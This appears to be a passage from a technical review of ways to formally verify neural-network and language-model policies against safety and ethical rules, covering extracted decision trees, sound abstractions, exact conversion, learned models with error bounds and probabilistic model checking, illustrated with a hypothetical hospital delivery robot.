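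Two of the paper's statements are inconsistent with its own numbers. One concerns teams of seven drones. Farooq and Iqbal put the error in each pair's collision probability at no more than 0.08 percentage points, multiply by 21 pairs to get a worst case of 1.68 points, and conclude that the total stays well below the 1% limit. But 1.68 points already exceeds the limit, and adding the estimate of 0.41% brings the total to 2.09%. For five drones, the same reasoning gives 0.3% plus 0.8 points, or 1.1%, which is also over the limit. The real error is probably much smaller, since the simulated collision rate for seven drones was 0.38%, close to the estimate. The 0.08 points is also not a proven maximum, because it is the amount by which the collision estimate moved when they halved the calibration data.

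The other statement, that the safety deviations all lie within the 95% confidence intervals, does not match the table, where every deviation is larger than the interval beside it. The interval widths match the standard formula for a rate estimated from 10,000 independent episodes, so they describe the uncertainty in the network's figure. For separation, the network's interval runs from about 97.5% to 98.1%, and the tree model's 97.2% lies outside it. For collisions and boundary violations, rounding could explain why the deviations exceed the intervals. The tree model and the networks therefore differ measurably, although the safety differences are small and favour the networks.

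### Simulating the network without a surrogate

The simulations alone would have supported the claim about the networks, without any trees. A collision rate of 0.2% in 10,000 episodes means about 20 collisions, which puts the true rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. For a hospital that accepts a 1% breach rate, about 300 independent runs are enough if the network blocks nobody in any of them, by the rule for clean tests in the section on fidelity.

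Measuring the surrogate's fidelity takes no fewer runs than testing the network directly. To show that at most 1% of trips contain a disagreement between the two, the hospital needs about 300 trips without one. If the network is in control on those trips, the hospital can check whether it blocks anyone. That test is easier to pass because many disagreements are harmless.

Sampling can't prove that something never happens, and showing that it happens in fewer than one in a million runs takes about three million runs without it. Bounding the disagreement between the surrogate and the network tightly enough to support the same limit takes just as many runs. Sampling also depends on a realistic simulator, but the model checker's environment model can be wrong in the same ways.

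### What the surrogate adds

A verified surrogate is mainly useful for listing candidate failures of the original network. One of the trees that König and colleagues extracted for cart-pole failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so random testing would need about eight million runs on average to find one failure. A counterexample from the model checker gives such a starting state directly, and if the network shares the fault, a single run from that state can expose it.

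To test a counterexample, the hospital starts the network in the same state, makes the simulated people move as they do in the counterexample, and compares the actions step by step. There are three main outcomes:

- The network breaks the rule too. The hospital has found a real fault, at least in the simulator, and fidelity no longer matters.
- The network chooses a different action at some step and avoids the breach. The hospital can add that state to the training data and extract a better tree.
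- The network takes the same actions throughout but no breach occurs. The simulator and the model checker's environment model must then differ, and one of them needs correcting.

Testing nearby starting states can also help, because the network may have the same fault in a slightly different place. If the counterexample is a set of runs that together exceed a probability limit, the hospital can start the network many times from the states where those runs go wrong. A network that passes all these tests may still have faults that the tree lacks.

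A tree can also suggest why the network acts as it does. Farooq and Iqbal extract subtrees that lead to collision-prone leaves and, at 8 to 15 nodes, are small enough to read. They also note that the trees have no feature for an assigned role, and infer that the drones specialise only weakly because they divide up the work opportunistically. That is a reasonable hypothesis about the networks, but the networks may use information that none of the 50 features captures. The hospital can test such a hypothesis by changing one feature of the network's input and checking whether the network's action changes.

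Finally, one measurement of fidelity covers many properties. If at most 1% of trips contain a disagreement, the two policies' probabilities differ by at most one percentage point for every property of a trip, including properties nobody had thought of when the measurement was made. But sampling also works well for long lists of properties. To show with 95% confidence that 18 kinds of breach each occur on fewer than 1% of trips, the hospital needs about 590 clean runs, compared with 300 for a single kind.

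The model checker's results can also make simulations of the network more informative. For every state, the checker can compute the probability that the tree will go on to block someone. Whenever the simulated network chooses a different action from the tree, the hospital can look up how much that action would change this probability if the tree took over afterwards. The average total of these changes per trip exactly equals the network's breach probability minus the tree's, provided that the simulator matches the model. This follows from the equation behind VIPER's bound, with the roles of the two policies swapped. Harmless disagreements contribute zero, so if most disagreements are harmless, this estimate can converge faster than a simple count of breaches.

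### Sound abstractions

Unlike a fitted tree, which leaves out some of the network's behaviour, a *sound abstraction* includes all of it, usually along with behaviour that the network doesn't have. As *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) explains, a property that holds for the abstraction must also hold for the network.

The hospital could turn its tree into a sound abstraction by keeping the tree's regions but giving each leaf every action the network takes anywhere in that region. The leaf for "person within two metres" would then contain both "pull over" and "drive on". The check would correctly fail, because the network drives at people when its load is urgent.

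For a stochastic network, a list of possible actions is too crude, since almost every action has some small probability. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computes lower and upper limits on each action's probability in each region. It uses mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method that can handle yes-or-no conditions such as whether a hidden unit is active. The model checker then works with these ranges instead of single probabilities.

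Suppose the network drives on with a probability between 1% and 5% when a person is ahead, and someone is ahead at each step with probability 0.1. Over 50 steps, the breach probability is between 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, and 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. The network therefore certainly fails a 1% limit and meets a 25% limit. To check a 10% limit, which falls inside this range, the hospital would have to divide the region into smaller ones to narrow the range.

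*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) analyzes a network that gives collision-avoidance advice to aircraft. The network could give different advice between sampled points, even where a plot of those samples shows continuous regions. The paper therefore uses a verification tool to find the advice that is possible in each cell of the state space. It then computes the highest probability of reaching a dangerous cell under any of those choices.

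Sound abstractions require access to the network's weights and a formal model of the environment. In the predicate-abstraction method that the review describes, people also have to supply the statements that define the abstract states. The biggest drawback is that somebody has to analyse the network region by region, which extraction was supposed to avoid. However, each analysis covers only a single decision, and Marzari and colleagues describe single-decision tools as the most mature tools for verifying reinforcement learning policies.

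In some cases the hospital needs only one such analysis. The previous section's proof that the robot never comes within one metre of a person standing still used a single fact about the repaired tree, that it never drives on when the person is within 2.2 metres. The hospital can check this same fact on the network. If a tool proves it, the rule holds for the network too, no matter how often the two policies disagree elsewhere.

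### Proofs that the two policies agree

If the tree and the network choose the same action in every state that the tree can reach, they produce the same trips, and every result about the tree holds exactly for the network. The hospital can prove that they choose the same actions by testing both on all twelve possible observations.

For larger finite models, *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* describes a way to build a tree that matches a given policy in every state where the policy specifies an action. Each of those states becomes a constraint, and a solver searches for tests and leaf actions that satisfy all the constraints. To use this method, the hospital would have to list the states and record the network's action in each, and it could then give those actions to the model checker without building a tree.

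When observations are continuous, it is possible to convert some networks into trees exactly. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, do this for networks whose hidden units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Their algorithm starts with all possible inputs at the top of the tree and proceeds as follows:

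1. Find a hidden unit that is active for some of the inputs reaching the current node and inactive for others, and split the inputs accordingly.
2. Repeat until every unit is either always active or always inactive within each branch. The network's outputs are then simple weighted sums of the inputs.
3. Split further according to which action has the highest output.
4. Make a leaf wherever only one action can win.

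In their example, action 1 always scores 0.001, action 2 always scores 0, and action 3 scores x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The tree first tests whether x is positive. If it isn't, the tree selects action 1. If it is, the tree checks whether x exceeds 0.001 and, if so, selects action 3. The algorithm uses linear programming to avoid creating branches that no input can reach.

The hospital could then verify the tree and run the network. Chang and colleagues converted each of their test networks in less than a minute, and the trees were up to 21 times faster to verify than the networks in mountain-car and up to twice as fast in cart-pole. However, the networks were small, with layers of up to 32 units in one mountain-car example. When they gave the solver the whole episode at once, verifying even the tree for a mountain-car network with a single hidden unit took more than 60,000 seconds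 for episodes longer than 64 steps. In cart-pole, verification didn't finish within that time for any controller beyond 10 steps. They covered longer episodes by enclosing the reachable states in rectangles every step or two.

The number of inputs is the main obstacle. The limit on the tree's size includes a factor for each hidden layer, which grows as the layer's width raised to the power of the number of inputs. Doubling the width of one layer therefore multiplies the limit by 2⁴ = 16 for cart-pole's four inputs, and by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, for a network with 50 inputs. The tree's tests also use weighted sums of all the inputs, so these trees are easier for a solver to handle than for a person to read. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves a similar equivalence for networks with a single output unit. Both proofs assume exact arithmetic,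 but a deployed network rounds its numbers, so it could differ from the tree very close to a boundary.

### Learned models with error bounds

All of this assumes the environment model is correct. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) learn a model from the policy's experience and bound the resulting error. They build on *bisimulation*, which *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) describes as one of the strictest forms of state abstraction. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and rewards and if, for every action, they have the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. Two corridor states that differ only in the colour of a visitor's coat are bisimilar if the colour doesn't affect the labels, the rewards or anyone's movements. Merging such states doesn't change the probability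 of blocking someone.

A learned model usually achieves this only approximately. Delgrange and his co-authors run the network and train an encoder that gives each state a short binary code, with some bits reserved for the labels so they aren't lost. They also learn the probabilities of moving from one code to another and a distilled policy that chooses its action from the code. A model checker can handle the resulting finite model.

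Let L be the average total variation distance between the model's prediction of the next code and its true distribution, in states that the distilled policy visits in the real environment. Then

average error in the breach probability ≤ γL / (1 − γ)

Here γ is a discount factor, so a breach after t steps is weighted by γᵗ. The model can have an error of L at each step, and the discounted errors add up to L(γ + γ² + γ³ + …), which equals the right-hand side. The proof assumes that the process keeps returning to the same set of states, as it does when episodes restart, and that the codes preserve the labels.

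Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, distilled policies up to ten times faster with an improved version, and used it to check how likely the policies were to fail before the end of an episode. With their discount factor of 0.99, γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so multiplying their reported losses by 99 gives the bound on the error:

| Task | Model states | Reported loss | Bound on the error | Computed failure value |
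|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| Mountain-car | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

Every bound is far above 1, so none of them limits a probability. An error of at most one percentage point would require a loss of about 0.0001.

The way they measure the loss accounts for part of this. Estimating L directly would take many samples of what follows the same state and action, so they estimate an upper limit on L, the average probability that the model gave to codes other than the one that actually came next. If the environment is random, this is above zero even for a perfect model. For example, if a person appears in the corridor with probability 0.1 at each step, the estimate for a perfect model is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18, and the bound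 is about 18. The measured bound can therefore be useful only where the next code is almost certain. Estimating the bound to within 0.01 with 95% confidence would also take more than 200 million steps, compared with about 22,000 for the loss.

Even a tight bound would not apply to the original network. Delgrange and colleagues state that their guarantees are valid only for the distilled policy. They show that this policy earns about as much reward as the original, but two policies can earn similar rewards and still treat people differently. The bound therefore addresses errors in the environment model, which the other methods ignore, but not differences between the surrogate and the original network.

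Newer bounds have similar problems. The bound on lost value in *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. It also covers only policies built from the abstraction, not a network that already exists.

### Conditions for controllers with memory

For recurrent networks, Papazov and colleagues prove that an extracted controller acts identically to its network on every valid input, however long, if a certain condition holds. For controllers they extract by grouping nearby hidden states, the condition is *graph stability*, which means that no further run of the network would change the extracted graph of memory states. The proof relies on the fact that if adding a new run leaves the graph unchanged, the graph must already have contained every step of that run.

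This condition is almost as strong as the conclusion, and Papazov and his co-authors stress that a graph that has stopped changing is evidence that the condition holds but doesn't prove it. For their five networks, the graph reached its final form after 4, 23, 42, 143 and 1,870 runs. They used 2,000 runs in total for the last network, and stopping at 1,500 would probably have produced an incomplete controller.

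They prove a different condition sufficient for a special type of network whose hidden state is a list of weights, one for each memory state, with nearly all the weight on a single one. Let ε now be the *leakage*, the largest total deviation of this list from having all its weight on the correct memory state. Let μ be the smallest lead that the correct action has over any other when there is no leakage, and ρ the largest rounding error in a score. Leakage can reduce the lead by at most ε, and rounding by at most 2ρ, so the network always chooses the correct action if

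μ > ε + 2ρ

With a lead of 0.9, a leakage of 0.3 and a rounding error of 0.01, the condition holds, because 0.9 is greater than 0.32. But it must hold at every step of every valid run. In the trained networks, each transition puts all but about 0.0000002 of the weight on one memory state. Over five million steps, these losses could in principle add up to the whole weight, and some test runs are longer. On a hospital trip of 200 steps, they would add up to less than 0.0001, so a delivery robot could meet the condition much more easily. But the hospital would have to train a network of this type from the start, with observations from a small set of symbols.

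### Rare situations and comparisons between people

Ethical rules often concern people whom the robot seldom meets, and results about these people transfer poorly from the tree to the network. Suppose the tree and the network disagree at least once on 1% of trips, and 2% of trips involve a patient on crutches. If all the disagreements fall on those trips, the tree could give way to every patient on crutches while the network blocks half of them, although the overall breach probabilities differ by only one percentage point. In general, the error for a particular group can be as large as the overall error divided by the fraction of trips that involve that group.

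The bisimulation bounds are also loose for rare states. For two particular states with the same code, the average error is multiplied by the sum of 1/frequency for each state, which is 2,000 if each makes up one step in a thousand. Farooq and Iqbal likewise warn that their results assume drones that start in random positions, and might not hold for drones that start close together. For rare situations, the hospital does better to simulate the network's encounters with patients on crutches and apply the 300-run test to those encounters alone.

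Comparing groups of people is harder still, because the errors for the two groups can add up. If the tree blocks 1% of staff and 1% of visitors, and the network's rate for each group may differ from the tree's by up to one percentage point, the network could block no staff and 2% of visitors.

A tree can also pass a check for equal treatment because the extraction removed the evidence of unequal treatment. Suppose a person is ahead in 2.5% of states, one person in ten is a visitor, and the network drives at a fifth of visitors but never at staff. A tree that gives way to everyone disagrees with this network in only 0.025 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.05% of states, so CART is unlikely to add a test for the uniform. The model checker would then correctly prove that the tree treats staff and visitors alike.

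A check on a sound abstraction would not miss the discrimination, but it could report discrimination that doesn't exist. Suppose the network pulls over when a person is one metre away and drives on when they are two metres away, for visitors and staff alike. An abstract state that covers both distances allows either action for either group, so the check can't rule out that the robot drives on for visitors and pulls over for staff.

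A more reliable test is to compare the network's own actions on the ten pairs of observations from the section on writing rules, where the two observations in each pair differ only in the uniform. This test is conclusive if the network has no memory and always picks the same action for the same observation. If the network works from camera images, the hospital would have to create pairs of images that differ only in the person's clothing, and even finding no difference in the network's actions would only give a statistical limit on how often clothing changes them.

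## Running the surrogate, or checking the network itself

Imitation errors matter only because the hospital checks one policy and runs another. It could avoid this by running the tree on the robot instead of the network, or by keeping the network and giving the model checker the network's own actions. If neither is practical, the surrogate can still supply test cases.

### Putting the tree in the robot

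Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a model built to explain another must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which. The user also has two models to debug. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends a model that people can understand directly. Rudin sees opaque models as tools for exploring the data, for instance to find out what performance is achievable.

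An extracted tree can fill that role, with the network serving only as its teacher, and its fidelity to the network then no longer matters. The corridor tree that gives way to everyone was a bad surrogate because it hid the fact that the network drives at people when the load is urgent, but as the robot's policy it is better than the network at giving way. If each wait takes three steps and driving past takes one, the 100 extra waits in the hospital's 10,000 recorded steps would add 2% to the total driving time, although all of the delay would fall on urgent deliveries.

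Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more from interpreting the results, which let them correct errors in the data. COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors but is no more accurate than three rules about age and past crimes. These examples involve single predictions, however, and a small tree can lose much more performance in control tasks, as the half-cheetah tree with 1,024 leaves did.

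The tree also needs named features while it runs. The program that turns camera images into distances will often be a neural network too, and the proof assumes that its output is correct. If the program misses a patient on crutches in dim light, the robot will drive on even though the proof about the tree is still valid. Replacing the network with a tree may therefore only move the part that nobody can check from the policy to the image-processing program.

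Not every tree is interpretable in Rudin's sense, either. Rudin cites the estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, and many of the trees in earlier sections have hundreds of tests. The hospital can still verify such a tree, but its staff can't easily read it and object to a particular branch.

### Does a simpler policy cope better with a new ward?

Many researchers have reported that programs, including trees and finite-state machines, generalise better than neural networks to situations unlike those in training. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) repeated some of these comparisons in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* and found that much of the difference came from how the networks had been trained.

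In one comparison on a car-racing simulator, the networks took 54 seconds per lap on the training track and the programs took 61, but the networks crashed on two new tracks where the programs finished. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected the programs did better because they drove more slowly, so they trained new networks with half the usual weight on forward speed. Of 30 networks, 13 learned to complete the training track, at 77 seconds per lap. Of those 13, 76% also completed the first new track and 69% the second.

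In a set of grid puzzles, the programs had received only a few facts about neighbouring cells, while some of the networks had received the whole grid. A simple network given the programs' observations and its own last action scored perfectly on four of the five puzzles, even on grids of 100 × 100 cells, compared with two for the programs.

In the task of leaving a parking space, finite-state machines solved 26% of the training cases and 16% of cases with tighter spaces, while networks solved 86% and 18%. However, two of the 30 machines solved all 100 of the tighter cases they were tested on, and none of the 15 networks did.

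The hospital therefore shouldn't choose a tree merely because it expects a tree to cope better with a new ward. The network may cope just as well if it has fewer, more relevant inputs or a reward that favours caution. With either policy, the hospital should also rerun the model checker on a model of the new ward.

### Asking the network for its action in every state

In 2022, Gross and three co-authors introduced COOL-MC, the tool used in the bridge and sepsis studies described earlier. It builds the Markov chain the same way as for a surrogate, but uses the network itself to choose the action in each state. It then passes the chain to the model checker Storm.

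This method has no imitation error because it queries the network directly. When the construction reaches a state with a person two metres ahead and an urgent load, the network outputs "drive on", and the chain includes whatever follows. The checked model therefore contains the fault that was missing from the tree. The method works the same way whatever the network's size and design, which affect only how long each query takes.

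The main limit is the number of states. The team ran these checks on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

| Task | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Time to build and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 5 seconds |
| Crazy Climber (a climbing game) | 57,344 | 8,193 | 3 minutes |
| James Bond (an Atari game) | 172,032 | 159,744 | 33 minutes |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 56 minutes |
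| Avoiding two obstacles, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | out of memory |

The policy shrinks some models much more than others. On the 10 × 10 grid, the chain has nearly as many states as the MDP but only a quarter of the transitions, 29 million instead of 119 million. This reduction was enough for Storm to finish, after it had run out of memory on the full MDP. A corridor with two people, 500 possible distances and 50 speeds for each, and two kinds of load would have (500 × 50)² × 2 = 1.25 billion states, far more than any of these models.

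Stochastic policies produce larger chains, because every action with a positive probability must be included. Gross and Spieker show that following only the most likely action in each state can be misleading. In a version of Crazy Climber, this shortcut gave a collision probability of 0, but the probability was 1 when all the policy's actions were included. The property had no time limit, so even an action that the policy rarely takes could eventually cause a collision. The full chain had 40,960 states instead of 8,192 and took 22 minutes instead of two and a half.

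The proof covers the network's behaviour only at the observations in the model. In the sepsis study by Gross, each of the 716 patient conditions is a cluster of similar cases, and the network received the cluster's average values. A real patient has other values, for which the network might choose a different treatment. Similarly, if the corridor model uses whole metres, the check does not cover what the network does at 2.4 metres.

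Finally, the method requires a policy without memory. In principle, one could add a recurrent network's hidden state to each state of the chain, but different histories seldom produce exactly the same hidden state, so branches would rarely merge. If each step has two possible outcomes, a 20-step trip has about a million branches and a 50-step trip about 10¹⁵. An extracted controller with a few memory states avoids this growth, which is a good reason to accept some imitation error.

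### Real-valued distances

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, account for observations that fall between the listed ones. Their algorithm, MOSAIC, builds a sound abstraction of the network and its environment together. Each abstract state is a box, such as all distances from two to three metres.

For each action, MOSAIC computes bounds on a score that is negative wherever the network chooses that action and positive elsewhere. If both bounds are negative, the network chooses the action throughout the box. If both are positive, it never chooses the action in that box. Otherwise, MOSAIC halves the box and computes the bounds again. Suppose the network pulls over below 2.5 metres and drives on above that distance. The box is then split in two, and the abstraction allows either action because the robot could be in either part. The model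 checker uses the worse choice at every step, so it gives an upper bound on the network's probability of failure.

In MOSAIC's experiments, networks with three layers of 64 units balanced a pendulum or a pole on a cart, and a fault gave every action a 20% chance of being carried out twice. The abstractions covered only seven steps, yet the one for the pendulum grew to about 225,000 states, and the analysis took about 50 minutes. The environment also had to be deterministic apart from these faults, which rules out people who move unpredictably. MOSAIC can find starting regions from which a network is safe for a short time, but a 50-step trip through a busy corridor is well beyond these results.

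Gross and Spieker point out that their method has no limit on the time horizon and only has to query the network. Which of the two methods suits the hospital depends on whether it worries more about the gaps between listed distances or the length of the trip.

### Keeping the surrogate to look for faults

If the network reads camera images or has a long memory, and a tree would perform too badly to replace it, the hospital can keep the network and use the surrogate as the previous section described. The hospital replays the surrogate's counterexamples on the network and treats the surrogate's branches as hypotheses about why the network acts as it does. Any claim that the network obeys the rule is then based on simulation.

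Rudin gives an example of how a surrogate can suggest the wrong reason. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores. The model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Similarly, a tree might test for a staff uniform when the network responds to how fast people walk.

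When the hospital can list the states, it can look for the reasons behind the policy's decisions without a surrogate. Gross discovered the sepsis policy's reliance on earlier fluid doses by disconnecting one input at a time, rebuilding the chain and calculating how much the survival probability changed. A second test, which shuffled the values of one input at a time, also ranked the earlier fluid dose first in 93% of the states. These results describe the network itself, at least for the average patients in the model.

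### Language models that choose actions

A language model can also serve as a policy. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends COOL-MC to such policies. One program turns each state into a written prompt, and another extracts an action from the model's reply. For the corridor robot, the prompt might describe a person two metres ahead and an urgent load, then list "drive on" and "pull over" as the choices.

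They tested five small open models on three tasks. A taxi must not run out of fuel, a walker must cross a slippery frozen lake without falling into a hole, and a trader must not go bankrupt. The table shows the probability of failure, with networks trained by reinforcement learning for comparison:

| Policy | Taxi | Frozen lake | Trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
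| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's 0 on the lake means that the walker never falls in, but only because it never gets across. The chain has only four states, and the shortest route to the goal visits seven cells. A check of safety alone would have passed this policy.

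The chains in the table were small. The language models' chains had 4 to 17 states in the lake and taxi tasks, and up to 691 for the trader. Nearly all the time was spent generating replies. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of the lake. The models were small enough to run on the team's own machine, so their failures are weak evidence of what the best language models could do in late 2026.

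Each result applies to one combination of model, prompt, random seed and parser for the replies. Gross and colleagues fixed the seed so that the same prompt always produced the same reply. If the hospital rewords the prompt or lets the model sample its replies freely, the policy changes and needs a new check. Gross and Spieker's method for stochastic policies could in principle handle sampling, but the software that ran the models didn't give access to the models' probabilities.

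### Checking the text as it is generated

Language models are *autoregressive*, meaning they generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each with a probability that depends on the tokens before it. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) represents this process as a Markov chain in which each state is the text so far and each transition adds a token.

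A complete chain would be enormous, so the procedure prunes it. It follows only tokens with a probability of at least 0.5%, and drops any text whose total probability falls below one in 10,000. It also stops after 20 tokens. The probability of everything it cuts off is recorded, which gives a bound for any property of finished texts:

P(chain) ≤ P(model) ≤ P(chain) + P(cut off as unlikely) + P(cut off as too long)

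For example, suppose the texts that remain in the chain satisfy a rule with probability 0.90, and the procedure has cut off texts with a total probability of 0.08 for being unlikely and 0.02 for being too long. The true probability is then between 0.90 and 1. The procedure also discards malformed texts, but these don't widen the interval, because no continuation could make them well-formed.

The main test used a small model, with a vocabulary of 53 tokens, that plans how to manufacture a part. Spieker and colleagues checked eight versions trained on different amounts of data. The version trained on 15% of the data got every test plan right when it always chose the most likely token. But the chain contained only 90.7% of its probability on average, so if it sampled its tokens instead, it could produce output outside the chain up to 9.3% of the time. With 70% of the data, that share fell to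 2.6%.

They also checked that shaping operations come before finishing operations such as fine grinding. For a version trained on only 1% of the data, the checker found a plan that begins with grinding and has a probability of 0.35%. For versions trained on 10% or more, it found no plan in the wrong order, though the pruned texts might contain some. For the version trained on 70% of the data, the probability of a wrong order is between 0 and 2.6% on average. Much lower pruning thresholds still left about 1.9% unaccounted for in a sample of 200 parts, so the method could not establish a typical limit of 1%. This problem affects prohibitions most, because every pruned text has to count as a possible breach.

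The second test used a model that writes chemical formulas, with 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. The chains for 200 short prompts averaged 13,150 states, and each took about nine minutes to build and check. For 110 of the prompts, the chain contained no chemically valid molecule. For the other 90, valid molecules had an average probability of 8.4%, and all finished formulas together had 24.8%. The remaining 75.2% was outside the finished part of the chain, so the interval for the probability of a valid molecule could be as wide as 8% to 84%.

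Longer texts make this worse. If a model gives its preferred token a probability of 0.9 every time, the probability of even its most likely text falls below one in 10,000 after 88 tokens, and the procedure discards the text. Two replies of a few paragraphs can also have the same meaning in different words, but the chain treats them as unrelated.

### Networks written by a language model

The language model can also write a policy that then runs without it. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), a language model receives the code of an MDP and a formula, and writes every weight of a small neural network. If it has a list of the best actions in each state, it can use the list to correct the weights. COOL-MC then checks the network. If the formula does not hold, the language model receives the computed probability and examples of the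 network's actions, and edits the weights again.

This works partly because a network can reproduce a tree's threshold tests exactly when its inputs are whole numbers. If d is the distance to a person and relu(x) is x for positive x and 0 otherwise, then

relu(d − 2) − relu(d − 3)

is 1 if the person is at least three metres away and 0 if they are nearer. Two hidden units are enough for this test.

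Gross used two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on the frozen lake, the stock market and a two-job version of the taxi task. The largest task had 14,551 states. All 18 networks reached the best achievable probability on the first attempt, including 0.822 for crossing the lake. Two of the six taxi networks failed completely when Gross added a third job, so the proofs did not carry over to a slightly longer task.

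A further test concerned a rule that comes closer to an ethical obligation, since a taxi without fuel strands its passenger. The taxi must finish two jobs and never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel before then:

P≥1 [ ¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U two jobs done ]

All six runs produced a network that satisfies this. In one of them, the first network chose a best action in only 37.9% of the listed states but satisfied the rule with probability 1. Correcting it against the list raised that share to 98.4% but lowered the probability of satisfying the rule to 0. One round of feedback from the model checker repaired it. None of the first network's errors broke the rule, but the corrected network made at least one that always did, so a hospital that compared the two by their agreement with the list would have chosen the wrong one.

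The proof is about the finished network, so it holds however the language model arrived at the weights, and even though 40 of the model's 95 answers had the wrong number of rows or layers. Gross suggests that the same loop could repair networks trained by reinforcement learning. So far, the networks have had at most two hidden layers of 32 units, and the language model has to write out every weight.

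### What these methods leave out

A language model agent usually has its earlier messages in the prompt, writes replies of any length, and calls tools such as a web browser or a database. Each of these breaks an assumption. Because the prompt includes earlier messages, the same situation rarely produces the same prompt twice, so the chain keeps growing, as it does for a recurrent network. Checking a formula about free text requires a program that decides whether a reply is, for example, deceptive, and the proof is only as reliable as that program. With tools, the MDP would also have to include everything they can return, which nobody has modeled for the web.

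A hospital could still verify part of such an agent. If the language model receives only the current distance and load, and may only choose between "drive on" and "pull over", the hospital could check all its decisions by running the twelve possible prompts. These restrictions would make the agent much less flexible.

The options compare as follows:

| Option | What the proof is about | What it needs | When to prefer it |
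|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tree or controller | the policy that runs, if its features are correct | reliable named features and a model of the environment | the surrogate performs well enough to replace the network |
| Query the network in every reachable state | the network, at the observations in the model | a finite model of manageable size and a policy without memory | the network must stay and the states can be listed |
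| Abstract the network and environment together, as MOSAIC does | an upper bound on the network's failures over whole ranges of states | the network's weights and equations for the environment | observations are real numbers and a few steps are enough |
| Keep the network and use the surrogate to find faults | the surrogate only | a simulator in which to replay counterexamples | the network has a long memory or reads images, and no surrogate can replace it |
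| Build a chain from a language model's tokens | the language model's finished texts, within an interval | token probabilities and a program that judges each text | the texts are short and follow a fixed format |
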